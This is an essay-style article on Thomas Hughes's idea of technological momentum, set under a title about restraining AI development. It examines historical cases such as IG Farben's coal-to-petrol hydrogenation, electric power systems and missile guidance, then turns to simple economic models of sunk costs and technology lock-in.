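# Technological momentum and the restraint of AI development

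## What technological momentum means

Technological momentum is the tendency of a mature technological system to keep growing in its established direction because of the people and resources already committed to it. Historians and philosophers often use the idea to consider whether a society can still refuse a technology on moral grounds once people have built it into daily life. The American historian Thomas P. Hughes, who first trained as an engineer, introduced the term. He developed the idea in studies of electric power and of German hydrogenation, a chemical process that can turn coal into petrol. In its memorial to him, the Society for the History of Technology credits Hughes with defining much of the field's vocabulary.

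Hughes wanted to explain how systems grow. Writers who borrow the term often fail to separate his explanation from the question of whether it has any bearing on moral criticism.

### Systems and their phases

A technological system consists of machines together with the firms, skills, laws, finance and users that make them work. *High variability discourse in the history and sociology of large technical systems* (Joerges, 1999) reproduces a much-quoted list of components from a 1987 chapter by Hughes. The list includes turbogenerators, transmission lines, investment banks, university teaching programmes and regulatory laws. Even a coal mine can belong to a system, since people adapt it to serve that system. In *Momentum*, a short essay on the concept, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg gives the example of airlines, which need airports suited to their aircraft, trained pilots and mechanics,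 and rules for sharing the airspace. If one component is removed, the people in charge of the others have to adjust.

The boundaries of such a system are vague. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, find no agreed definition, so they list attributes instead. Large technical systems mix social and technical parts, extend over large areas, need coordination, vary in design and, once mature, resist change. The sociologist John Law held that anyone a system's builders are forced to take into account is already inside the system. On that view, an effective protester is part of the system, so the claim that systems withstand outside criticism is nearly true by definition.

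Hughes divided a system's life into phases. During invention, someone devises a new kind of product or service. During development, the inventor and backers give it the economic, political and social features it needs to survive outside the workshop. Transfer takes the system to another region or country, where engineers usually have to adapt it. Growth adds capacity and reach, and momentum follows. The chapters of *Networks of power*, Hughes's 1983 book on electrification, roughly follow this order. His lists vary a little from one work to the next. He also warned that the phases overlap and backtrack, according to the reading notes on the 1987 chapter in Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*.

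Two parts of Hughes's account explain why technological systems tend to keep growing. The first is the reverse salient, his name for a component that has fallen behind the rest of the system. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the example of the ship's compass. Iron hulls and electric motors disturbed the magnetic compass just when longer-range guns made errors of bearing more serious. Improvements to other parts of the ship had thus created a new problem, which Elmer Sperry and other inventors, funded by a naval arms race, addressed with the gyrocompass. The second is the load factor, the ratio of a system's average output to its maximum output over a period. A plant that can supply 100 units an hour but averages 40 has a load factor of 0.4, so its owners are paying for capacity that mostly stands idle. They look for customers who will use it at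 other hours, which often means expanding over a wider area.

### Mass, velocity and direction

In physics, momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, and velocity includes direction. Hughes identified a counterpart to each in technological systems. The mass consists of machines, devices and structures, plus the businesses, government agencies, professional societies and schools around them. In 1987 he wrote that the mass arises especially from the organisations and individuals with an interest in the system. Velocity is the system's rate of growth. He called this rate "perceptible" but gave no unit for it. The system's direction is toward the goals its builders have been pursuing.

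In his 1994 essay "Technological Momentum", Hughes attributed this momentum to acquired skills, special-purpose machines, very large physical structures and organisational bureaucracy. An engineer with twenty years' experience of one process would be a beginner at another. A machine that does only one job is worth little to a buyer who needs a different job done. Dams and factories last for decades and are expensive to remove. The salaries of a bureaucracy's staff depend on the work continuing.

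Hughes wrote in 1987 that technological systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum". He was distancing himself from the popular view that technology has escaped human control, a view the historian Melvin Kranzberg called an intellectual cliché in *Technology and History*. In one of the studies that Joerges excerpts, momentum likewise comes from purposeful action within limits set by earlier decisions. According to another passage in his collection, the high-momentum systems of the interwar years did look autonomous, which pleased managers because they wanted less uncertainty.

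The metaphor fails in at least two ways. First, a body moving through empty space keeps its speed with no further push, whereas a power company or an airline needs wages, fuel and repairs every year and halts when people stop paying for them. It keeps going only because people repeatedly decide to renew it. Second, a boulder at rest has no momentum yet is very hard to move, and many old technologies resemble the boulder. *on immovable technologies* (2012), a blog essay, raises this objection to Hughes's label, arguing that "momentum" suggests movement while the result is often paralysis. The objection is fair, and it points to a distinction that is important for restraint (a deliberate decision to delay, limit, stop or abandon a technology that people could have pursued). Continued operation means running what already exists, while continued development means spending anew to extend it or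 to build its successor. Hughes's definition strictly concerns growth, but writers who use his word often mean only continued operation.

### Between determinism and social construction

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society accordingly. In a careful defence of this view, *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. He argued that productive technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order. As evidence, he noted that inventors in different places often make the same discovery at about the same time, that most advances are small steps, and that informed people can predict the general line of progress. He attributed this order to limits on what a society knows and what its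 industries can make. For example, nobody could build a useful steam engine before foundries could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Technology then shapes society through work, because a factory needs a different labour force and a different chain of supervision from a craftsman's shop. Heilbroner heavily qualified this argument. He granted that social incentives steer invention and recommended a "soft determinism", in which machines influence social relations without dictating them. He also confined the problem to an era in which market economies had released technical change while public means of guiding it remained rudimentary.

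His evidence concerns the order in which technologies become possible. It is much weaker evidence that a society must adopt them, and his own examples suggest otherwise. Even if the order is fixed, a society could still refuse at each step. Hero of Alexandria built a steam device in antiquity, and no steam industry followed. Interchangeable parts failed in France and England, where there was little government or market interest, and succeeded in America with government support. The blog essay *technological inevitability* (2008) adds the water mill, which was never fully developed in the ancient world.

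The rival view, the social construction of technology, is that social groups decide what form a technology takes. Pinch and Bijker (1984) set it out in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, and their best-known case is the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century, sporting cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men each had different problems with it, and makers offered each group different machines. Nobody at the time could tell which would survive. On this account, the relative strength of the groups settled the design, and the argument ended when the groups that mattered considered their problems solved, whether or not an engineer would have agreed.

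Hughes thought that each school was partly right, and that the balance between society shaping technology and technology shaping society depends on a system's age and size. Social construction shows most clearly during development, when the design is still open and a determined group can change it easily. In the 1880s, for example, cyclists could still argue about what a bicycle was. Once a system has grown large, it exerts a soft determinism of its own on other systems and on the people around it, as a motorway does on commuters who have to accept its route. The Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change before its harms are known, is a closely related idea. Martin, reviewing Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), the collection in which the 1994 essay appeared, also places Hughes between the two camps, and notes that hardly any historian of technology still defends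 strict determinism.

Systems can also lose momentum as they age. Hughes thought that only a very large shock, such as a war, could break a system's momentum. Sovacool and colleagues also cite the historian Richard Hirsh's finding that social and regulatory movements, combined with technical change, can alter it. They add later phases to Hughes's scheme, which would otherwise make old systems look permanent. In these phases, builders rearrange a mature system, rivals or critics contest it, and it eventually declines, as American electric streetcars and British coal did.

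Belief in technological determinism can add to a technology's momentum even if determinism is false. If investors, officials and engineers all expect a technology to prevail, they put their money and careers into it, and those commitments are what Hughes meant by mass. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

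### The mechanisms

Hughes described the workings of momentum loosely. Economists and psychologists have sharper names for several of them.

A *sunk cost* is money or effort already spent that stopping cannot recover. Someone who bought a car last year will not get the full price back, and each trip now costs only fuel and wear, so it makes sense to drive on some trips where the train would have been the better choice before they bought the car. *Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already been spent on it, as when the owner pays for a third repair on a hopeless engine because the first two were expensive.

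A *network effect* occurs when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app is worthless to its only user. A person whose whole family uses one app has a reason to stay even if a rival protects privacy better.

*Complementary investment* is spending on things that are worth more alongside a given technology. A household with a cordless drill buys a saw and a sander that take the same battery, and each purchase makes switching brands more expensive. Firms behave similarly. Hughes recounts that Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a line of products in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, and he often had to set up a new organisation to make and sell his inventions.

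*Path dependence* describes a process whose outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. The first person to cross a snowy field leaves a track, the next finds it easier to follow, and by evening there is a path that nobody planned and that may not be the shortest. The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known formal model of the idea. Feenberg uses the term in a stronger sense, for a choice that cannot be undone, but path dependence and irreversibility should be kept separate because many path-dependent outcomes can be reversed with enough effort or money.

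*Lock-in* is a state in which each user would be worse off leaving the established option than staying with it, even if another option would serve all of them better. For example, if everyone in an office exchanges documents in an outdated file format, anyone who switches alone can no longer work with colleagues, although everyone would gain if they all switched together. This kind of lock-in is mainly an obstacle to people acting one at a time. It is a much smaller problem for an employer or a legislature that can move everyone together, so it does not by itself show that collective restraint must fail.

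### Three claims

Someone who says that a technology has too much momentum to stop may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that people keep operating established systems long after the original reasons for them have faded. A stronger claim is that established systems create pressure for further development, so people who have built one version will fund the next. Reverse salients and load factors give some reason to expect this, at least while a system is still expanding. The strongest claim is that established systems defeat moral objections. Feenberg comes close to this when he writes that large systems "overwhelm the puny protests of human beings", though in the same essay he calls for government regulation and urges developing countries to choose carefully before committing. "Defeat" is also ambiguous here, since an objection can be correct even if it changes nothing.

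Evidence that a technology persists does not support the other two claims, as Feenberg's example of the American car shows. Developers built remote suburbs, cities dismantled their public transport, and the dense neighbourhoods that buses and trolleys had served well disappeared. A resident of such a suburb who gives up driving may have no way of getting to work, so the cars and roads persist. But voters in her county could refuse to fund a new ring road, and she could still get to work on the existing roads. Her need to drive is also no reason to dismiss the objection that exhaust fumes harm the children who live beside the road. She can accept that objection, vote for stricter emission limits and lower speeds, and still drive to work after both become law.

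## The historical cases behind the idea

Hughes introduced technological momentum in 1969, in an article on hydrogenation in Germany between 1898 and 1933. He wanted to explain why IG Farben, the largest chemical company in the world, signed a contract with the Nazi government in December 1933 to make petrol from coal. Prosecutors at Nuremberg later cited the contract to support a conspiracy charge against the firm's officials, which the tribunal did not uphold. According to Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, Hughes wanted to draw attention to "a compelling dynamic force usually ignored by historians", not to refute the prosecutors. Hughes thought this force had been growing inside the firm since the First World War.

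### From ammonia to petrol

Ammonia is the raw material for nitrogen fertilisers and for most explosives. Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form it at high pressure, and between 1909 and 1913 Carl Bosch turned Haber's laboratory reaction into an industrial process at the German chemical firm BASF. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) explains how difficult the work was. Alwin Mittasch and his assistants ran about 6,500 experiments on 2,500 substances to find a cheap catalyst, a material that speeds up a reaction without being consumed. Hot hydrogen also made ordinary steel brittle, so Bosch's engineers put a low-carbon lining inside a perforated steel shell. BASF opened its first ammonia plant at Oppau in September 1913 and a second at Leuna in April 1917. By the end of the First World War, the two plants could make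 620 tonnes a day.

After the war, BASF sold its ammonia for peaceful uses, but in Hughes's view this did not fully occupy the chemists and engineers, who had mastered a difficult technique and wanted to apply it to new problems. The firm also had an expensive plant to keep running. Hughes called these pressures the drive to create and the drive to produce.

Methanol came next, in 1923. Chemists can make this alcohol from carbon monoxide and hydrogen under similar conditions, and many of the same people worked on it. A BASF patent application of July 1923, which Stranges lists in a later chapter, names both Mittasch and Matthias Pier, who went on to direct the firm's research on coal.

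The process for making petrol came from outside BASF. Friedrich Bergius began turning coal into oil in 1912–13 by reacting it with hydrogen at high pressure, and after the war he developed the method at a plant in Rheinau. By 1920 his company had run out of capital. In May 1925 BASF paid 2.85 million marks for a controlling interest in the company that held the international rights, and in December BASF merged with seven other firms to form IG Farben. Pier then divided Bergius's single step into two, first turning coal into heavy oil and then breaking the oil down into petrol. He also found catalysts that could withstand the sulphur in coal. Several executive directors objected to the cost, but Bosch campaigned for the project personally and won. The firm built its petrol plant at Leuna in 1927. Output had reached 70,000 tonnes a year by late 1929, which disappointed the executives, and 100,000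 by 1931, according to Shields's account of Hughes's article.

Coal petrol cost about 190 marks a tonne to make, more than double the price of imported petrol, and the Depression then ruined the market. In the record of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, a prosecutor put the firm's losses on hydrogenation before the 1933 contract at more than 300 million Reichsmarks, roughly half its nominal capital. Heinrich Bütefisch, a manager at Leuna, disputed the figure, saying that it included about 150 million spent on experiments and that income from patents and know-how should be deducted. The firm made one large sale of know-how to Standard Oil of New Jersey. According to *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978), the American company agreed in 1927 to provide a complete hydrogenation plant and $30 million of its stock in return for details of the process.

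The government solved the firm's problem with a contract on 14 December 1933. According to a trial document in the Mazal Library, the Reich Ministry of Economics guaranteed the price and volume of sales, and officials submitted the agreement to Hitler personally. In return, IG Farben would expand Leuna to 350,000 tonnes a year. The contract ran for ten years and required the firm to hand back excess profits, which came to 91 million Reichsmarks. Hughes concluded that the technology had "hung heavily upon the corporation that developed it" and so contributed to its decision to cooperate with the Nazis.

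The firm's managers also had an interest in telling the story this way, because they would have less to answer for if their contracts were attributed to compulsion. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *The Meeting of Defendants Buetefisch and Gattineau with Hitler in November 1932* records that a company history of Leuna, which prosecutors entered as an exhibit, introduces the men who developed the petrol process with the words "historic compulsion". The managers' interest is a reason to check Hughes's explanation against what the executives decided at each stage, though it does not make him wrong.

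### Hayes's correction

The historian Peter Hayes, in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch* (1987), calls Hughes's article excellent and path-breaking but says that his own book on IG Farben supersedes it. Hayes's explanation rests on executives and their views of the German economy. Bosch and Krauch were accomplished scientists who admired each other and had the same technical interests, but under the Nazis Bosch came to represent a liberal view of the economy and Krauch a nationalist one. Bosch opposed the regime, although the industry he had built gave the regime a reason to recruit Krauch. Their different paths suggest that long experience of high-pressure chemistry was not enough to draw managers towards the Nazi state.

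Hayes describes the pressures on firms more generally in a 2008 lecture, *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*. He argues against Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner, who believe that companies kept much of their freedom to decide. In Hayes's view, the regime combined guaranteed profits with threats. In 1934, for example, it forced brown-coal companies to finance Brabag, a new producer of synthetic fuel. Executives who considered refusing usually feared losing markets or specialised knowledge to a more cooperative rival. The fear of losing specialised knowledge is quite close to what Hughes had in mind. Most of Hayes's examples date from after the petrol contract, so they better explain why firms continued to cooperate than why IG Farben signed.

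Hughes's first causal step, from wartime ammonia to new products, holds up well because the staff, the site and the high-pressure methods all carried over. They also influenced which process the firm chose, since Bosch backed Bergius's high-pressure method over Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch's rival process. But someone had to overrule the directors who objected to the cost, and a different head of the firm might have sided with them.

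The evidence supports a weaker form of Hughes's second step, that past commitments kept Leuna going through the Depression. Stranges puts the plant's capacity at 300,000 tonnes of synthetic petroleum a year by 1931, about three times the petrol output that Hughes reported. (The figures are not entirely consistent, since Bütefisch gives 300,000 tonnes as the initial output in British Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee's *Synthetic Oil Production in Germany* (1946).) In testimony in the Mazal Library, a witness recalled telling the Nazi official Gottfried Feder that Leuna had to limit production to 100,000 tonnes for financial reasons. The money already spent was apparently enough to keep the plant running, but the firm would not expand it without a guarantee.

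Hughes's mechanism cannot by itself explain the third step, from a troubled plant to a contract with the Nazis. According to Krammer, IG Farben had already asked the government of Kurt von Schleicher, the last chancellor before Hitler, to guarantee it against losses on further expansion. Two of its managers had met Hitler in November 1932. The firm seems to have wanted a guarantee from whoever was in power. Momentum helps explain why it asked, but the government had its own reasons for agreeing. Bütefisch testified that the Reich had requested the 350,000 tonnes, and he thought the aim was obviously to save foreign currency. The government also raised the duty on imported petrol, which reached 270.90 Reichsmarks a tonne in 1936, more than coal petrol cost to make. By 1944 Germany had twelve large hydrogenation plants producing over three million tonnes a year. It is hard to see who would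 have paid for them if the state had not been preparing for war.

### Electric power in three cities

In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared the growth of electricity supply in Berlin, London and Chicago. Engineers in all three cities could draw on much the same knowledge and equipment, but they built different systems. The blog essay *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* summarises the result as a few large power stations in Chicago and in Berlin, and a great many small ones across London.

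Hughes attributed much of the difference to politics. In Chicago, the utility manager Samuel Insull bought up competitors and concentrated generation in large stations, with little obstruction from the city. Berlin's government contracted with a private company, took a share of the revenue and set conditions on the service. In London, dozens of local authorities guarded their right to control supply in their own districts, and Parliament repeatedly failed to agree on a plan for the whole city. Just before the First World War, Greater London had about seventy generating stations and ten different frequencies. Hughes thought this fragmentation held back London's industry while Chicago's grew quickly.

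The three cities differed in more than their politics, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of politics, but it counts heavily against the idea that electrical technology had one natural form. It also complicates the idea of momentum, because each small London supplier had its own machines, staff and customers to protect, and those commitments worked against the larger system that many engineers wanted. They delayed the change for years, until Parliament set up a central board in 1926 to build a national grid.

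Hughes's other well-known example from electric power is the competition between direct and alternating current. Direct current flows one way, while alternating current reverses direction many times a second. Thomas Edison's first systems in the 1880s used direct current at low voltage and could serve only customers within a mile or so of the station, because the wires lost too much power as heat over longer distances. The power lost in a wire is *I*²*R*, where *I* is the current and *R* the wire's resistance, while the power delivered is the current multiplied by the voltage. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the current to a tenth for the same power, and the loss to a hundredth. Transformers could raise the voltage of alternating current cheaply, but no comparable device existed for direct current at the time. On the other hand, direct current already ran reliable motors and streetcars,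 and utilities had spent heavily on equipment that used it.

Engineers developed the rotary converter, which turned alternating current into direct current, so neither side had to scrap its system. A utility could now generate alternating current at a large station, send it a long way at high voltage, and convert it near the customers who still needed direct current. In 1892, Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston, a maker of alternating-current equipment, to form General Electric. In 1896, General Electric and its rival Westinghouse agreed to share patents. Hughes saw the outcome as a technical coupling of the two systems alongside these business agreements.

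Coupling let the old investment survive without blocking the new technology. Alternating current took over most new construction, while some direct-current networks ran for decades more. Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, did not end the last direct-current service in Manhattan until 2007, but for most of that time hardly anyone was developing the system further.

The blog essay goes further and suggests that direct current could have won if engineers had made the right breakthroughs. High-voltage direct-current lines exist today, but they depend on electronic converters that nobody had in the 1890s. The evidence that politics influenced the layout of the three cities' systems is much stronger than the evidence that either current could have won.

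### The dam at Muscle Shoals

In his 1994 essay, Hughes used the dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to show how a single large structure can influence later plans. The American government began building it on the Tennessee River in 1918 to power factories making nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, which left the government with a very large source of electricity and no obvious use for it. Shields reports that Hughes compared the dam to a magnetic field that attracted projects suited to it.

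Several people had plans for the site. In 1921 the carmaker Henry Ford offered to lease the dam and buy the nitrate plants, and he proposed an industrial region along the river. Senator George Norris, who wanted the government to own and run the site, opposed him. Congress twice passed bills based on Norris's plan, but Coolidge blocked the first and Hoover the second. In 1933, under Franklin Roosevelt, Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, which took over the dam and built others along the river.

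Hughes was right that the dam outlasted its original purpose and made some plans more attractive than others. Without the dam, nobody would have proposed an electricity scheme of that size for Muscle Shoals. But it suited Ford's plan and Norris's equally well, so it cannot explain why public ownership won. Elections and votes in Congress decided that. If Hoover had won in 1932, the dam might have ended up serving a private company.

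### Missile accuracy as an expected trend

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, traces the history of guidance systems for nuclear missiles, where the apparent momentum was a steady improvement in accuracy. The usual measure of accuracy is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads would fall. This radius was a mile or more for the first American intercontinental missiles, and by the 1980s it was about a hundred metres for the MX missile. The figures alone can make it seem that missiles naturally become more accurate as engineers learn more.

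MacKenzie thought this explanation left out the people who kept the trend going. Inertial guidance uses gyroscopes and accelerometers inside a missile to track its movement without any outside signal. Charles Stark Draper and his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology believed they could keep improving these instruments and promised their military sponsors that they would. Air Force officers who wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos needed the accuracy and found money for it. Competing laboratories then had to plan for the same improvements or lose contracts. Everyone invested in greater accuracy because they expected it, and their investment helped produce it, which is why MacKenzie described the trend as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

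He supported this with cases where the buyers had other priorities. Airlines also used inertial navigation, but an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight was good enough for them. Once manufacturers reached that level, they worked mainly on cost and reliability, and accuracy improved much more slowly. The American Navy put less emphasis on accuracy in its early Polaris missiles, which it intended mainly for retaliation against cities, than in the later Trident II. Engineers in these programmes shared much of the same knowledge, so a natural tendency in the technology would not easily explain the differences.

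This is better evidence about causes than the hydrogenation story alone, because MacKenzie could compare closely related technologies under different sponsors. An admirer of Hughes could fairly reply that laboratories, officers and contracts are the kind of organisational commitments he meant by momentum. But an expectation of greater accuracy can disappear much faster than a plant like Leuna, whose reactors would have remained standing if IG Farben's managers had lost faith in coal petrol. Once sponsors stop paying for greater accuracy, the trend may end even if every laboratory is still open.

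### Objections and the choice of cases

Shields found only two histories, electric power and hydrogenation, in which Hughes used momentum to explain a narrative at length. The later examples are mostly short illustrations. Shields also notes that the concept changed between the two histories. In 1969 Hughes described momentum as a dynamic force, with drives to produce and to create. By 1983 he called it conservative, because it made mature systems resist abrupt changes of direction. Only the drives he described in 1969 bear directly on the claim that established systems create pressure for further development.

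In *The Shock of the Old*, the British historian David Edgerton (2008) complains that promoters of new technologies too often set the agenda for discussing technology's past. In Distillations' *Not Counting Chemistry*, he points out that people in the early twentieth century used horses alongside cars and kerosene alongside electricity. He adds that a true history of invention would be mostly failures, since most inventions, even patented ones, are never used.

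Edgerton does not discuss momentum by name in that article, but his account of coal petrol raises problems for Hughes's argument. The fuel never competed on world markets and was useful mainly to governments seeking self-sufficiency. Spain made it from 1956 to 1966. South Africa began in 1955, using the rival Fischer–Tropsch process, and expanded after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Germany's own plants provide stronger evidence. After 1945, those in West Germany switched to refining crude oil, while Leuna and some others in the East, cut off from Western oil markets, continued hydrogenating coal and tar into the early 1960s. The plants and skills had a common origin, so the later difference probably had more to do with politics and access to oil. The comparison is imperfect, because the Allies banned coal hydrogenation in 1945 and did not fully lift the ban in West Germany until 1951.

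A reasonable defence of Hughes is that most of the failures in Edgerton's history of invention never acquired large factories or thousands of trained workers, so Hughes would not have expected them to have momentum. Skill also continued to matter after the war, since BASF was still selling its technology to Spain in 1950. But this defence limits the theory to systems that had already become large, and those systems had already found someone willing to pay for their growth.

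Philip Scranton, an American historian of industry, warned against fitting technical change into a single general story and urged historians to look at local conditions in his contribution to the 1994 collection that also contains Hughes's essay. His later book *Endless Novelty* (1997) examines American firms that made furniture, jewellery, machine tools and other goods to order or in small batches. Their workers had years of specialised skill, but much of its value came from being able to change designs when customers wanted something new. Accumulated skill therefore does not always commit a firm to one direction. Hughes could answer that he was writing about large systems with special-purpose equipment, not furniture workshops. That seems right, but it means historians must show how specialised the skills and machines were before attributing anything to momentum.

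The most serious weakness of the founding cases is that Hughes chose them because the systems grew. Suppose a historian studies ten systems that grew and finds heavy early investment in all ten. The historian can't tell from these cases how often heavy investment leads to growth, because another ninety systems may have had equally heavy investment and failed. In that case, only one in ten heavily funded systems grew. To estimate how strong momentum is, researchers need to start with systems that had similar commitments and follow all of them, including those that people abandoned.

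Case studies are still good for tracing how one event led to another. The patent record connects Mittasch's work on ammonia with Pier's work on coal, and the trial records show what IG Farben wanted from the government. A table of a hundred investments and their outcomes would probably leave out both. Comparisons within a case, such as Leuna before and after the guarantee or military and civil navigation, also reduce the selection problem a little. Case studies can show that a mechanism operated in a particular place, but not how often it prevails.

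Historians who use the theory also risk circular reasoning. In *American Genesis* (1989), Hughes discussed setbacks to large systems, such as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. His example of a large enough shock to EBASCO, an electric utility holding company of the 1920s, was the Great Depression. If historians call a system's growth momentum and call whatever stops it a sufficiently large shock, no outcome could count against the theory. To avoid this, they would have to judge the strength of the momentum before knowing what happened next.

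Shields tries to make such judgements possible with a "momentum profile", which lists a system's overall momentum, its goals, and the forces helping or hindering it. His example is American passenger aviation in about 2007. He rates its momentum as large but roughly constant, with high demand driving it and fuel and security costs holding it back. The profile is more orderly than Hughes's metaphor, but it has no units, and two people could easily produce different profiles of the same industry.

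Shields also describes a large system, urban fire protection in the United States, that developed without obvious momentum. Until the end of the nineteenth century, great fires regularly destroyed parts of American cities. Local governments, water suppliers, engineers and equipment makers gradually built the protections that ended these fires, and nobody managed the whole effort. If Shields is right, historians cannot infer momentum from growth alone, even when a system has spread to every large city in a country.

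## Economic models of sunk costs, network effects and complementary investments

It is hard to tell from the historical record alone how much of the Leuna plant's survival through the Depression was due to money already spent and how much to trained staff, customers or politics. Economists have built simple models that examine such causes one at a time, which makes it possible to calculate how strong an objection must be to stop a technology at each stage of its life.

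### Sunk costs

Suppose a company wants to build a power plant. Construction will cost £100 million, running the plant will cost £30 million, and its sales will bring in £150 million. These figures are present values, meaning what future payments are worth today. At 5% interest, £105 due in a year has a present value of £100. If the company closed the plant on the day it opened, it could sell the parts for £20 million, but they will be worth nothing by the end of the plant's working life. The plant will also harm its neighbours while it runs, and an official who can forbid the plant puts a money value on that harm.

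Before construction, the plant would yield a net gain of 150 − 30 − 100 = 20, so the official should forbid it if the harm is more than 20. After construction, the company has spent the 100 whether or not the plant runs. Running the plant now yields 150 − 30 = 120, while closing it yields only the 20 from scrap. Closing the plant therefore forgoes 100, so the official should close it only if the harm is more than 100.

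An objection worth 50 is strong enough to stop the plant from being built but too weak to close it afterward, even though neither the official nor the company has made a mistake. Construction raises the bar for objections by 80, the part of its cost that the company cannot get back. If the company could sell the parts for the full 100, the bar would stay at 20. The bar rises gradually during construction. Once the company has spent half the money, and the half-finished plant would fetch 10 as scrap, finishing it is worth 150 − 30 − 50 − 10 = 60, so an objection worth 50 already fails. Some people would also treat the lost 80 as a reason in itself to carry on, which is irrational escalation, but the result does not depend on that error.

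If the official knew from the start that the harm would be 50, she could refuse permission. The Collingridge dilemma arises when she does not know. Suppose there is one chance in four that the harm will be 50, and otherwise there will be none. The expected harm is 12.5, which is less than the benefit of 20, so permission looks reasonable, with an expected gain of 7.5. But if the harm turns out to be real, the plant will stay open anyway, and society will be 30 worse off than if the company had never built it. Waiting until the harm is known would avoid this loss and give a gain of 20 three times out of four, or 15 on average, so waiting is better if the delay costs less than 7.5. This works only if researchers can find out about the harm without building the plant.

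### Continued operation and continued development

Sunk costs protect only the plant that already exists. If the company proposes a second plant with the same costs and earnings, none of the money has been spent yet, so the gain is again 20 and an objection worth 50 is enough to stop the project. The same is true when the first plant wears out and the company wants to replace it. In this model, sunk costs can keep a technology in use until its equipment wears out, but they give nobody a reason to build more of it. IG Farben's refusal to expand Leuna without a government guarantee is consistent with this.

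Whether a firm abandons a technology also depends on the alternatives. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis state the usual rule that a firm with fixed assets will keep using an inferior technology as long as the running cost of the old equipment is below the total cost of the new. Suppose a new, clean plant costs 70 to build and 10 to run, and earns 150, the same as the old plant. A company starting from nothing would choose the clean plant, because it would gain 70 instead of the 20 it would gain by building the old kind. A company that already has the old plant would keep it, because running it yields 120, while scrapping it for 20 and building the clean one for a gain of 70 yields only 90.

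The official should now close the old plant, because switching costs the company only 30 and the objection is worth 50. The same objection was too weak when the only alternative was no plant at all. If a filter costs 15 and removes all the harm, the official could also order the company to fit one, and the plant would still be worth running. An objection too weak to justify leaving the company without a plant may therefore still justify changing how the plant runs or replacing it sooner.

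### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how network effects can decide which of two new technologies prevails. Arthur introduced the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which begins with an island where people are driving cars for the first time and may use either side of the road. If by chance more of them keep left, keeping left becomes safer, and soon everyone does it. The winning side need not be the better one, and nobody could have predicted it from what the drivers wanted.

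In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B at once and keep it. Adopters of kind R naturally prefer A and adopters of kind S prefer B, but both get more from a technology that more people have already adopted. If *m* people have already adopted A and *n* have adopted B, the payoffs (in slightly simplified notation) are:

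| Kind of adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | *a* + *rm* | *b* + *rn* |
| S | *c* + *sm* | *d* + *sn* |

R adopters naturally prefer A, so *a* > *b*, and S adopters naturally prefer B, so *d* > *c*. Each R adopter gains *r*, and each S adopter gains *s*, from every earlier adopter of the same technology. An S adopter will choose A over B when *c* + *sm* > *d* + *sn*, which rearranges to *m* − *n* > (*d* − *c*)/*s*. R adopters would choose A anyway, so from then on every newcomer chooses A and A's lead keeps growing. By the same reasoning, every newcomer chooses B once *n* − *m* > (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

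Suppose each kind of adopter prefers its own technology by 3 and gains 0.1 from every earlier adopter of the technology it chooses, and ties go to the leader. A lead of 30 is then worth 3, which cancels the preference, so everyone chooses the leader from that point on. Before that, each R adopter raises A's lead by one and each S adopter lowers it by one. If each new adopter is equally likely to be R or S, the lead follows a random walk, which takes an average of 30², or 900, adopters to get 30 ahead in either direction, with a standard deviation of about 730. If it takes exactly 900, the winner has 465 adopters and the loser 435. The competition is already over at that point, though someone looking at market shares of 52% and 48% would probably think it was still open.

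Suppose a government decides to oppose A when its lead has reached 100, which is worth 10 to any newcomer. An S adopter already prefers B by 3, so a subsidy just over 7 would win her over, while an R adopter would need just over 13, since ties go to the leader. A subsidy of 5 would change nobody's choice. To bring A's lead below 30, where S adopters choose B without a subsidy, the government would have to win over 71 newcomers in a row. If it paid each of them just enough, the total would be about 460. At the beginning, when neither technology had a lead, R adopters would have needed only 3 each and S adopters nothing. Arthur likewise concluded that small subsidies will not revive an excluded technology, while large ones can drive out the dominant one, and that a government with a clear favourite should act at the outset.

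Arthur's "small events" decide the winner only if the two sides are closely matched. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, gives a formula for each technology's chance of winning when one kind of adopter is more common. With the numbers above, A wins about 77% of the time if 51% of arrivals are R adopters, and about 99.8% of the time if 55% are. A modest majority therefore nearly always gets the technology it prefers, although that technology may still harm people who never use it.

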